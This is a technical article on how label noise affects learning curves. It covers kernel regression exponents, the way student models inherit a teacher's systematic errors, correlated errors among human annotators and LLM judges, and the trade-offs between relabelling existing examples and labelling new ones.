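With η₊ = 30% and η₋ = 10%, the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.67. Where the true probability of +1 is 0.6, even a learner with unlimited data will predict −1 and be wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%. Unequal flip rates can therefore cause classification error that more data won't remove.

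The shift affects only ambiguous inputs, because where the true class is certain, it remains the more common label as long as both flip rates are below 50%. Someone who knows the rates can undo the shift by predicting +1 whenever the estimated probability of observing +1 is above (1 + η₋ − η₊)/2, which is 0.4 in this example.

### Noise and the exponent in kernel regression

With a fixed number of features, noise makes the 1/n term larger but does not change its exponent. The exponent can change when the learner uses more features as its data grow. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (*Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, 2021) worked out when this happens in kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on the features (often infinitely many) that a kernel defines.

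They choose uncorrelated features, order them from most to least variable, and assume two power laws:

- Feature k has a variance of k^(−α), with α greater than 1. A large α means that the data vary mostly along a few directions.
- The part of the target that depends on feature k has a mean square of k^(−1−2αr). A large r means that the target depends mostly on the leading features.

Let s = 2α · min(r, 1). Without label noise, the excess error falls as n^(−s). With noise and the best ridge penalty, it eventually falls as n^(−s/(1+s)), and the exponent s/(1+s) stays below 1 however easy the task is. If α = 2 and r = 1/2, then s = 2, and the exponent is 2 without noise and 2/3 with it. Ten times as much data then divides the excess error by 100 without noise and by 4.6 with it.

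A rough argument with ordinary least squares gives the same exponents when r is at most 1. Suppose the learner uses only the first k features. The features it leaves out contribute a squared bias of about k^(−s)/s, and noise adds a variance of σ²k/n. Without noise, k can grow almost as fast as n, and the error falls as n^(−s). With noise, every extra feature costs σ²/n, and the best choice is k = (n/σ²)^(1/(1+s)). For s = 2 and σ² = 1, this gives:

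| Examples n | Best k | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.00375 |
| 64,000 | 40 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |

Each eightfold increase in data divides the error by four, as an exponent of 2/3 implies. The variance is two-thirds of the excess error in every row, so this learner stays variance-dominated however much data it has. Noise also raises the bias indirectly, because a well-tuned learner uses fewer features when the labels are noisier and so misses more of the target. If k is fixed, noise raises only the variance.

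The penalty in ridge regression has the same role as k. In the α = 2, r = 1/2 example, Cui and colleagues find that the best penalty shrinks as n^(−2/3). With no penalty, the error falls at the noise-free rate until it is about as large as σ², then stops falling. The same noise can therefore lower one learner's exponent and make another's error plateau.

In the same example, the noise-free rate holds well below about 1/σ examples, and the slower, noisy rate holds well above about 1/σ². For a σ of 0.01, these thresholds are 100 and 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Extrapolating from only the early part of such a curve would greatly overestimate later improvement. The crossover also explained why earlier papers, some using noise-free data and others noisy data, had reported different exponents for the same method.

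Cui and colleagues then tested the theory on real data, adding Gaussian noise to the labels. The tasks were telling odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST), telling T-shirts from coats (Fashion MNIST), and predicting the critical temperatures of superconductors. They estimated α and r from the data instead of fitting them to the learning curves. The estimates imply exponents of about 0.25 to 0.36 without noise and 0.20 to 0.26 with it.

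Without a penalty, the error clearly levelled off on both image tasks when the noise was large, and some Fashion MNIST curves showed both the fall and the plateau. With the best penalty, the evidence was weaker because the two predicted exponents are so close. The noisy rate seemed to appear on MNIST, only the noise-free rate was visible on Fashion MNIST, and the superconductor data could not separate them. The derivation took limits in an order that existing theorems did not cover. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) note in a follow-up, *Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions*, that others have since proved the rates under weaker assumptions. They also find a similar crossover in classification.

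Noise does not always lower the exponent. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a learner that keeps a separate record for each distinct input, such as a word. When the frequencies of the inputs follow a power law, the chance that the next input is new falls as n^(−β), with β below 1, and so does the noise-free error. With noisy labels, the learner averages the labels it has seen for each input. Noise then adds about σ²/n to the error per distinct input seen, and the number of these inputs grows as n^(1−β), so the total added error also falls as n^(−β). Noise therefore raises the constant but leaves the exponent unchanged. Hutter concedes that the model is unrealistic for deep learning, but it does show that noise lowers the exponent only if the variance from noise shrinks more slowly than the noise-free error.

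### Networks trained on artificial noise

In an early experiment, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every clean one, and their networks still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, the correct label was still the most common one for each digit, at about 10.9% of labels compared with about 9.9% for each wrong label. The networks needed larger training sets as the share of clean labels fell. If the noise multiplied the required training set size by the same factor at every accuracy, it changed the learning curve's constant and not its exponent.

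Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, measured whole learning curves for English-to-German translation. They trained transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. To make noisy versions of the data, they replaced 10% of characters at random, deleted 15% of words and mismatched 10% of sentence pairs. They did this separately for the English source and the German target. For D million sentence pairs, they fitted the loss

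L(D) = A · (1/D + C)^p

which falls as D^(−p) at first and levels off at A · C^p. One exponent, p = 0.296, fitted all three curves.

| Training data | Constant A | C | Limit of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.969 | 0.064 | 0.87 |
| Noisy source | 2.222 | 0.067 | 1.00 |
| Noisy target | 2.772 | 0.323 | 1.98 |

The last column is calculated from the fitted values. On the early part of the curve, the constants imply that a model needs about 1.5 times as much data with source noise and about 3.2 times as much with target noise. But more data could not always make up for the noise, because noise also raised the limit, which more than doubled for the noisy target. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether a larger model would have avoided the higher limit. Noisy targets should raise the limit at any model size, because the model learns to assign some probability to garbled output.

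The evidence for a shared exponent is weaker for the noisy target than for the other two data sets. With C = 0.323, the curve starts to level off at about three million sentence pairs, so most of the training sets are too large to show the exponent clearly. The evidence on natural noise is stronger. Bansal and colleagues filtered a large web-crawled data set in two ways, which lowered the constant from 2.50 to 2.24 with one filter and 2.13 with the other but left the exponent and the limit unchanged. The exponent was clearly lower only when another translation model, whose errors do have a pattern, generated the source sentences.

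In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022) got a different result with ResNet50, a standard image network, which they trained to tell nine plant species apart. They used up to 90,000 images that a robotic system had taken and labelled almost without error. They then changed 5% of the labels in both the training and the validation data to a random wrong species, but kept the 900 test labels clean. They trained five networks for each setting. With the noisy labels, the exponent for the share of wrong answers fell from 0.62 to about 0.38, and the exponent for cross-entropy fell from 0.58 to about 0.27. Halving the share of wrong answers therefore takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 3.1.

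Beck and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor, which could exaggerate the drop in the exponent. If 5% of labels are wrong, cross-entropy on clean test labels should not fall much below −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. Adding 0.05 to a loss that falls from 0.13 to 0.035 over a tenfold increase in data lowers the fitted exponent from 0.57 to 0.33, which is roughly the drop they found. This explanation works less well for classification error, which should have no floor when labels are flipped at random. For classification error, the kernel formula s/(1 + s) lowers the exponent from 0.62 to 0.38, as in the experiment. That may be a coincidence, because it is a single match and the formula comes from a theory of squared error in kernel regression, not classification error in a network.

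The kernel theory suggests why the two experiments disagree. Its exponent differs between noiseless and noisy labels. Once labels are noisy, the rough argument above gives an error that depends on n/σ², so doubling the noise variance has the same effect as halving the data, and it changes the constant but not the exponent. The plant labels were almost perfect before Beck and colleagues altered them. Translation data are noisy from the start, since a sentence has many acceptable translations and the training data contain only one. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits both results.

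### Corrupted text in language-model training

Subramanyam and colleagues added data quality to a standard scaling law for language models. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, their law is

loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

where Q is the share of uncorrupted samples and E is the floor. They trained a translation model on 0.5 to 2 million sentence pairs and a small language model on 0.1 to 10 billion tokens, lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 in seven steps, with three runs for each combination. In each corrupted sample, they replaced half of the tokens, with blank padding in the translation data and with random tokens in the language-model data. The fitted γ was about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for language modelling.

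Their conclusion that models are more robust to corruption than theory predicts rests on a comparison of two different exponents. Simple theories of effective sample size give a γ of at least 1, but in those theories γ is the power of Q in the effective amount of data. In the fitted law, the effective amount of data is D · Q^(γ/β), so the matching power is γ/β. Dividing the fitted γ by the fitted β, which is 0.25 for translation and 0.40 for language modelling, gives powers of about 0.7 and 1.0. A language-model data set with half its samples corrupted was therefore about as useful as a clean one half its size, as if the corrupted samples had been missing. In translation, it was as useful as a clean one about 62% of its size, so the model still learned something from the corrupted pairs.

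In this law, noise can change only the constant in the data term. As a check, Subramanyam and colleagues plotted the increase in loss against Q^(−γ) − 1 and found nearly straight lines through the origin, as expected if noise does not change the floor. With only three data sizes per task, though, a small change in the exponent or the floor would be hard to detect. Their way of adding noise may also have kept the floor from changing. A model can easily recognize a passage in which half the tokens are random, so it need not assign probability to random tokens in clean text.

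All these experiments keep the noise rate constant as the data grow, but people often collect the best data first. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) contains a theory of what happens when later data are worse. Its noise term is a variance divided by the number of examples. Suppose four equal batches of data have error rates of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%. The average error rate of all the data so far is 5%, then 10%, 15% and 20%, so it grows in proportion to the data. The paper predicts that the noise term will then stop falling. If the average error rate grows faster than the data, the term should rise.

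Exponents for clean and noisy data are also hard to compare when the two curves have different limits. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes cases in which the theoretical exponent is larger with noise than without it. The exponent describes only how fast a curve approaches its own limit, so a larger one does not mean that noise helps. For example, 1 + 1/n approaches 1 faster than 1/√n approaches 0, but 1 + 1/n is larger for every n.

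### Networks that memorize wrong labels

Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which seems to prevent label noise from averaging out. In some methods, fitting the wrong labels does prevent this. If 20% of labels are flipped at random and the true classes are well separated, a model that copies the label of the nearest training example is wrong on about 20% of new inputs, however large the training set is. A majority vote of the nearest 3 labels is wrong on about 10%, and a vote of the nearest 11 on about 1%.

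A perfect fit need not do this much harm. A flexible model can fit a wrong label using features that vary little across the data, so the error has almost no effect on predictions elsewhere. Cui and colleagues use this to explain why their unpenalized curves fall at the noise-free rate at first. With more data, improving further depends on those features too, and the noise in them begins to matter.

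Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that some networks need no protection against evenly spread label flips. With K classes and a flip rate below (K − 1)/K, these networks reach the lowest possible classification error as the data grow without limit. The proof assumes that the network is consistent, meaning its estimates converge to the true probabilities, so it does not cover a network that keeps copying individual wrong labels. It also does not quantify the damage at any finite sample size.

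Regularization can keep a model from fitting the noise. The most direct evidence comes from the kernel-regression experiments on images, where the error levelled off without a ridge penalty but not with one. The evidence from trained networks is less direct because few of the experiments compare regularized and unregularized training on the same noisy labels.

Early stopping works in a similar way. In least squares, gradient descent fits the most variable features first. With a step size of 0.1, it fits more than 99% of a feature with variance 1 in 50 steps, but only about 5% of a feature with variance 0.01. Stopping at 50 steps therefore keeps nearly all of the signal in the strong feature and very little of the noise in the weak one. By 5,000 steps, it has fitted more than 99% of both. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* finds that, in part of the range it studies, noise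 makes it better to stop earlier and put more of a growing computing budget into a wider model.

Some of the experiments on networks include these safeguards. Bansal and colleagues stopped training early on their smaller data sets and used dropout, a form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Subramanyam and colleagues showed the language model each example only once, so the model had little opportunity to memorize any of them. These results therefore provide little evidence about a network that trains on the same noisy labels until it fits them all.

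Noisy validation labels can be used to choose when to stop training, at least for two-class problems with equal flip rates. If the flip rate is η and a model's true error rate is e, its expected error rate on the noisy labels is η + (1 − 2η)e. With 20% flips, true error rates of 10% and 5% appear as 26% and 23%. The better model still has the lower expected error rate, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so detecting it reliably takes a larger validation set.

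## How a teacher's errors differ from random noise

Random label noise averages out because the error in each label is independent of the others. Most of a trained teacher's errors recur on similar inputs, so they do not average out. For example, a teacher that mistakes one photograph of a wolf for a dog will probably make the same mistake on similar photographs. The student then learns the repeated error as if it were part of the target.

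### Three errors of equal size

A teacher's label at input x is the true value plus up to three errors:

label = f(x) + b(x) + v(x) + ε

The shared bias, b(x), is the average error at x of all teachers trained in the same way. The term v(x) is how far this teacher's error departs from that average because of chance differences in its training, and the mean square of v(x) is the teacher's variance. The last term, ε, is random noise, such as an annotator's slips or the randomness in a language model's sampled answers.

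Suppose only one of these errors is present, with a mean square of 0.1. The student is a least-squares model with d = 100 features and N = 10,000 labels, and its features can express both the target and the teacher's errors. (A student whose features cannot express part of the teacher's error can avoid learning much of that part, as Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, show.)

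If the error in the labels is random noise, it adds dσ²/N = 100 × 0.1/10,000 = 0.001 to the student's excess error. If the error comes from the teacher's variance or shared bias, the labels are an exact function of the input that the student can represent, so the student learns that function, error included, and its excess error is 0.1.

| Teacher error | One teacher, 10,000 labels | One teacher, 100,000 labels | Average of ten independent teachers on 10,000 inputs |
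|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| One teacher's variance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Shared bias | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

More labels from the same teacher reduce only the effect of random noise. Averaging over more teachers also reduces the effect of their variance, but the bias they share stays at 0.1 no matter how many teachers there are.

### How training freezes a teacher's variance

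A teacher's variance often comes from random noise in its own training labels. Suppose the teacher is a least-squares model with the same 100 features, trained on 1,000 labels with a noise variance of 1. Its variance is then 100/1,000, or 0.1. Training fixes the effect of that noise in the teacher's weights, so the teacher makes the same error every time it labels a given input.

The student can recover these weights exactly from 100 of the teacher's labels if the inputs are varied enough to determine all 100 coefficients. It then has zero error against the teacher's labels, so the other 9,900 change nothing. Its learning curve measured against the truth is flat at 0.1 from then on.

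This also changes how the student's error splits into bias and variance. If someone retrained the student several times on new inputs labeled by the same teacher, every run would give the same predictions, so the student would appear to have no variance and a squared bias of 0.1. The teacher's variance has become bias in the student, and nobody could tell from a single teacher's labels that a different training set for the teacher would have changed the error.

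Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, derive a similar result for linear students in distillation, which trains a student on another model's outputs. The student's expected test error is the sum of three terms: the teacher's fixed error in full, the teacher's output noise multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the student's data grow, and the noise in the test labels. In experiments on the output noise, they trained 1,000 students at each of several noise levels on a house-price data set. The spread between students grew in proportion to the noise variance in linear regression, and faster than that in neural networks.

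Cui and Pei also propose asking the teacher for k responses to each input and averaging them, which divides the variance of the output noise by k. Averaging helps more when more of the student's error comes from that noise. If a teacher has a fixed error of 0.1 and output noise of 0.1, a student trained on 10,000 labels has an excess error of 0.101, and averaging ten responses to each input lowers it only to 0.1001. With 200 labels, the output noise would add 0.05, and averaging would remove most of that.

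### Averaging over teachers

Averaging K teachers with independent training accidents divides their variance V by K. In the example, ten teachers cut the student's error from 0.1 to 0.01, but labelling every input ten times takes 100,000 labels. Splitting the 10,000 inputs at random among the ten teachers is nearly as good. The student then learns roughly the teachers' average function, and their differences from it act like random noise:

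excess error ≈ V/K + (d/N) · V · (1 − 1/K)

This gives about 0.011 with ten teachers, 0.002 with 100, and 0.001 with a new teacher for every label, which is the same as for random noise. The error from a teacher's variance is therefore drawn once per teacher, whereas random noise is drawn again for every label.

However, if the ten teachers each train on their own 1,000 true labels, they use 10,000 in total, and a single least-squares teacher trained on all 10,000 would also have a variance of 0.01. Averaging is more useful when nobody can pool the data, or when the teachers are people or already-trained models.

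Real teachers are seldom independent. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* covers both cases: *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) derives the 1/K rule for uncorrelated errors, then adds covariance terms for teachers with similar designs or training data. If every pair of teachers has an error correlation of ρ, and each teacher's error has variance V, the average has an error variance of

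V · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

With V = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, averaging ten teachers leaves an error of 0.028, and no number of teachers can reduce it below ρ · V = 0.02, which is their shared bias. Equivalently, K correlated teachers reduce the error as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones would. This effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is five when ρ is 0.2.

### Errors of human annotators

An annotator's personal habit, such as calling every distant bird a plane, repeats the same error on similar images, unlike a random slip. These errors still average out over annotators with different habits. Errors from a shared instruction sheet, or from something none of the annotators knows, are shared bias. Disagreement between annotators is evidence of slips and personal habits, but it does not measure shared errors.

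The best-controlled evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had each of the 50,000 training images relabeled by three paid workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 18% of individual labels differed from the official ones, and a majority vote reduced this to 9.03%. If the workers had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, the vote would have reduced it to about 6%.

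To test whether the errors depended on the image, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters of similar images and counted how often workers gave each label in each cluster. They compared these frequencies with artificial noise that had the same confusion rates between classes but did not otherwise depend on the image. The human errors varied far more between clusters than the artificial noise did (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). That p-value overstates the evidence, because the test counted ten repetitions on the same images, and it does not measure how much the pattern affects a student.

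Wei and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, on the human labels and on artificial labels with matching confusion rates. With the official labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy on the test images.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
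| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The network trained on artificial labels that were 17.2% wrong was more accurate than the one trained on human labels that were 9.0% wrong. In this experiment, the pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. On a similar data set with 100 classes, though, the accuracy gap was only 1.2 percentage points, and early-learning regularization, a training method designed for noisy labels, did slightly better with the human errors.

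The 100-class data also contain probable cases of shared ignorance. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. On at least some of those images, a typical worker was more likely to give that wrong label than the right one, so asking more workers would make a wrong majority more likely. Other apparent errors arose because the task allowed only one label per image. For a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, workers often answered "man", while the official label was "flatfish".

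In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a model's predictions, and five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged example (or a sample of them, for the two largest sets). A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. By this measure, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the errors were mainly systematic.

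They then tested 34 trained models on the ImageNet photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first when scored against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. No model had seen these photographs in training, so a model could reproduce the wrong labels only if similar errors recurred in its training data.

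The size of the reversal is less informative. A model that gives the original label for an image cannot also give the corrected one, so some reversal is almost inevitable. The algorithm that proposed the corrections also relied on a ResNet-50's predictions, which may favour similar networks such as ResNet-18. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the ranking of the models largely unchanged.

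Even the workers who reviewed the labels made shared errors. They could choose the original label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither, and they spent about five seconds on each image. Experts who spent 67 seconds on each image chose the suggested label less often than the workers did (17.7% of flagged images, against 24.7%) and "neither" more often (10.6%, against 6.4%). The limited choice of answers probably pushed the workers towards the same mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues also found a few wrong corrections that all five workers had agreed on.

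### Errors that language-model judges share

Language models now do much of this labelling, often as "judges" that decide which of two answers is better. Developers use these decisions to evaluate and train other models. Several judges voting together are more reliable than one only to the extent that their errors differ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models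 improve. In that study, models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after controlling for accuracy.

Three studies from 2026 use the effective-number formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from the other in 1,000 sentence pairs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors in choosing the better of two answers, first with five small open-weight models under two prompts each and then with newer, more accurate models. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel that checks machine-made product labels for online shops. The last column below is 1/ρ, the highest effective number that adding judges with the same correlation could achieve.

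| Panel | Mean error correlation ρ | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven companies | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 21 configurations for product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

In Kohli's experiment, the panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of pairs and its best member on 71.8%. With the same individual error rates but independent errors, the panel would have reached about 94%. More elaborate voting rules recovered at most 11% of this gap. Using models from different companies helped little, as the three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from two companies.

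The effective number measures variance and, as Hossain and colleagues point out, does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose all the judges are right on the same half of the questions, and each has a 40% chance of being wrong on any other question, independently of the other judges. The average error rate is 20% and the error correlation is 0.25, yet a large enough panel would get every question right. Suppose instead that all the judges are wrong on one question in 17, and each has an independent 15% chance of being wrong on any other question. The error rate and correlation are the same as before, but even the largest panel gets about 6% of the questions wrong. These remaining errors come from questions on which most judges make the same mistake.

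This may be why the panels performed differently. The product-label panel in *SynthAVE* beat every one of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors probably explain part of the vote's lower score, but weaker models can also outvote the best one without making the same mistakes.

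Faulty reference answers can make judges look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. Six of those questions had a wrong reference answer or more than one correct option. Such extreme agreement was rare, and most reference answers in that test were sound.

The problem is worse for accurate judges, because faulty references make up more of their apparent errors. Suppose 4% of the references in a two-way choice are wrong, and each judge independently gets 4% of the questions wrong. The judges will appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.46, although their real errors are independent. The correlation of 0.56 among the three newest models, which were 91% to 93% accurate, could therefore be partly an artefact of wrong references. Hossain and colleagues flipped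 up to 10% of the reference answers at random and found little change, but they report this check for the open-weight judges, which were right only about 63% of the time.

### What counts as shared, and what agreement can miss

Whether a teacher's error counts as variance or shared bias depends on which teachers are averaged over. Hossain and colleagues compared judges fine-tuned from the same base model with different random seeds. The judges' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while errors from different models had an average correlation of 0.24. If the same correlations applied to a teacher error with variance 0.1, averaging over many seeds would leave nearly 0.04 of it, and averaging over many models would leave 0.024. The difference is bias for someone who can vary only the seed, but someone who can also change the model can average it away as variance.

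The same is true of human annotators. If they all follow one instruction sheet, its effects are shared bias. If different groups use independently written sheets, some of those effects become variance between groups, which averaging over the groups reduces. So calling teachers "unbiased" or "high-variance" means little unless you specify what differs between them.

Agreement reveals only the part of the error that differs. If two independent teachers have the same bias b(x) and individual deviations v₁(x) and v₂(x), with no random noise, the bias cancels when one label is subtracted from the other:

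E[(label₁ − label₂)²] = E[(v₁ − v₂)²] = 2V

Half the mean squared disagreement between teachers estimates their variance, regardless of the size of the bias. For example, teachers with no variance and a squared bias of 0.1 would all make the same errors, so their disagreement would be zero.

Unanimous labels are therefore more reliable on some tasks than on others. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. For CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues' data imply that all three workers chose the same label, but not the official one, on about 240 of the 50,000 images, or 0.8% of the unanimous cases. Independent, evenly spread errors would have produced only three or four such images. The official label may be wrong for some of the 240, since Northcutt and colleagues found 18 clearly correctable labels among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

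Measuring shared bias requires labels from a more reliable source. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find the errors they share. One teacher's mean squared error on such examples, minus half the mean squared disagreement between teachers, estimates the squared bias. This estimate will miss any bias that the trusted labels share with the teachers.

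Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The models may well share more errors than people do, but this comparison cannot detect errors that most people share, because it treats the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

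## What better labels are worth in each regime

Improving labels can mean reducing their random noise or removing a mistake that their source makes every time. For a least-squares student, both gains are easy to calculate, and which is larger depends on the amount of training data.

### The value of removing each kind of error

Suppose each training label is the true value plus a systematic error b, fixed at each input, plus random noise with variance σ². Suppose also that the inputs are fixed and that the student's d features can express b. With Π for the projection onto the feature space, the error of the student's predictions is

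Π(f + b + ε) − f = b + Πε − (f − Πf)

The last piece is perpendicular to the other two, and the noise averages to zero, so the mean squares add up:

excess error = A + B + dσ²/n

A is the mean square of the part of the target that the features cannot express, and B is the mean square of the systematic error.

Cutting the noise variance lowers the excess error in proportion to the share that label noise contributes. If label noise causes 60% of the excess error, halving σ² removes 30% of that error. Removing the systematic error subtracts B at every n, so it lowers the floor of the learning curve from A + B to A.

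The table adds a systematic error of B = 0.02 to the earlier example with d = 100, σ² = 1 and A = 0.05.

| Labels | 1,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.071 |
| Half the noise variance | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.075 | 0.0705 |
| No systematic error | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.051 |

With fewer than 2,500 examples, halving the noise variance is the better investment. With more than 2,500, removing the systematic error is better.

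Halving the noise variance always reduces the excess error as much as doubling the data. At n = 1,000, removing the systematic error helps only as much as adding 250 examples. But with more than 5,000 examples, removing the systematic error brings the excess error below 0.07, which is impossible with any number of the original labels.

Averaging two independent labels for every input halves σ². At n = 1,000, this takes 1,000 extra labels and lowers the error by 0.05, while at n = 10,000 it takes 10,000 extra labels and lowers the error by only 0.005. Correcting a faulty instruction sheet before labelling starts takes about the same work at either size, and if the sheet caused all of the systematic error, correcting it lowers the error by 0.02 at both.

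Better labels can still help when the learning curve is bias-dominated, because the student's bias includes any systematic error it has learned from its labels. In this case, variance is only an eighth of the excess error at 10,000 examples, yet removing the labels' systematic error lowers the excess error by a quarter.

The rule for random noise holds for any learner that is linear in the labels, because label noise adds variance in proportion to σ². Retuning the learner's penalty for the cleaner labels never reduces the gain. The rule for systematic error is less general. In ridge regression, for example, the systematic error can partly cancel the bias from the penalty, so removing the error gains less than B.

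### Relabelling or labelling new examples

A common way to reduce random noise is to collect several labels for each input and take a majority vote. The same effort could go into labelling new inputs. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

By the earlier flip-noise formula, the rescaled noise variance falls from 1.78 to 0.59, about a third of its original value. Labelling three times as many inputs once each would also cut dσ²/n to a third, so the two plans are equally good at reducing the effect of label noise.

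The choice then depends on the cost of inputs and on sampling variance. A vote of three labels on one input costs less than three new examples if inputs cost anything. If an input costs three times as much as a label, the vote costs as much as 6 labels and the new examples as much as 12. However, new inputs also reduce the variance from the draw of inputs, and relabelling does not. In the earlier least-squares example with random inputs and no systematic error, tripling the data from 150 examples lowers the excess error from 2.19 to 0.35, while dividing the noise variance by three lowers it only to 0.83. Starting from 1,000 examples, the two results are almost the same (0.086 with triple the data and 0.093 with a third of the noise variance).

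A vote is also more efficient with some labellers than with others. The figures below assume that the true class is certain at every input.

| Accuracy of one labeller | Accuracy of a majority of three | Noise variance, one label | Noise variance, majority | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 99 | 43.7 | 2.3 times |
| 65% | 71.8% | 10.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.78 | 0.59 | 3.0 times |
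| 90% | 97.2% | 0.56 | 0.12 | 4.6 times |

With poor labellers, the vote discards useful information because it treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous three. Averaging the three labels instead would reduce the variance exactly threefold, however accurate the labellers are.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared relabelling existing examples with labelling new ones by training decision trees on 12 data sets. They simulated labellers by flipping correct labels at random, and tested the trees on correct labels. When inputs were free, either approach could do better. On a data set of mushroom descriptions with 60% accurate labels, relabelling 100 examples did better than labelling new ones. With 80% accurate labels and only 50 examples to relabel, labelling new examples did better, because the 50 soon had nearly perfect labels and relabelling them could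 not improve the model further.

When an input cost three times as much as a label and the labels were 60% accurate, buying five labels for every input did better than buying one on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other. Sheng and colleagues also kept the split of the votes by giving the model a weighted copy of the example for each class that received votes. The weighted copies did at least as well as majority voting when labels were 60% accurate and made no difference when they were 80% accurate, as the table would suggest.

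Relabelling can also focus on doubtful examples. Choosing the examples with the most mixed labels worked badly in the long run, because it used most of the labels on a few examples and never returned to those whose labels were unanimous but wrong. Choosing examples on which both the labels and the model were uncertain worked much better. With 60% accurate labels, it gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly.

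Most of these results favour relabelling, but Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found that single labels often work better when inputs are free. They also flipped labels at random, and they stopped asking for labels once the majority was settled. With 80% accurate labellers, a best-of-three vote then needs an average of 2.32 labels instead of three. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 12 data sets with 55% accurate labels. Relabelling did better on only five, all with at least 100 features.

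Whether relabelling helped also depended on the type of learner. On simulated data with 50 features, 75% accurate labels and a budget of 500 labels, linear classifiers did better with single labels, while decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour models did better with relabelling. These last three can fit individual wrong labels, which voting makes rarer. A linear model already averages over many labels, so voting helps it less. Lin and colleagues noted that decision trees nearly always gained from relabelling on the real data sets but were still less accurate than logistic regression, so changing the learner may help more than relabelling.

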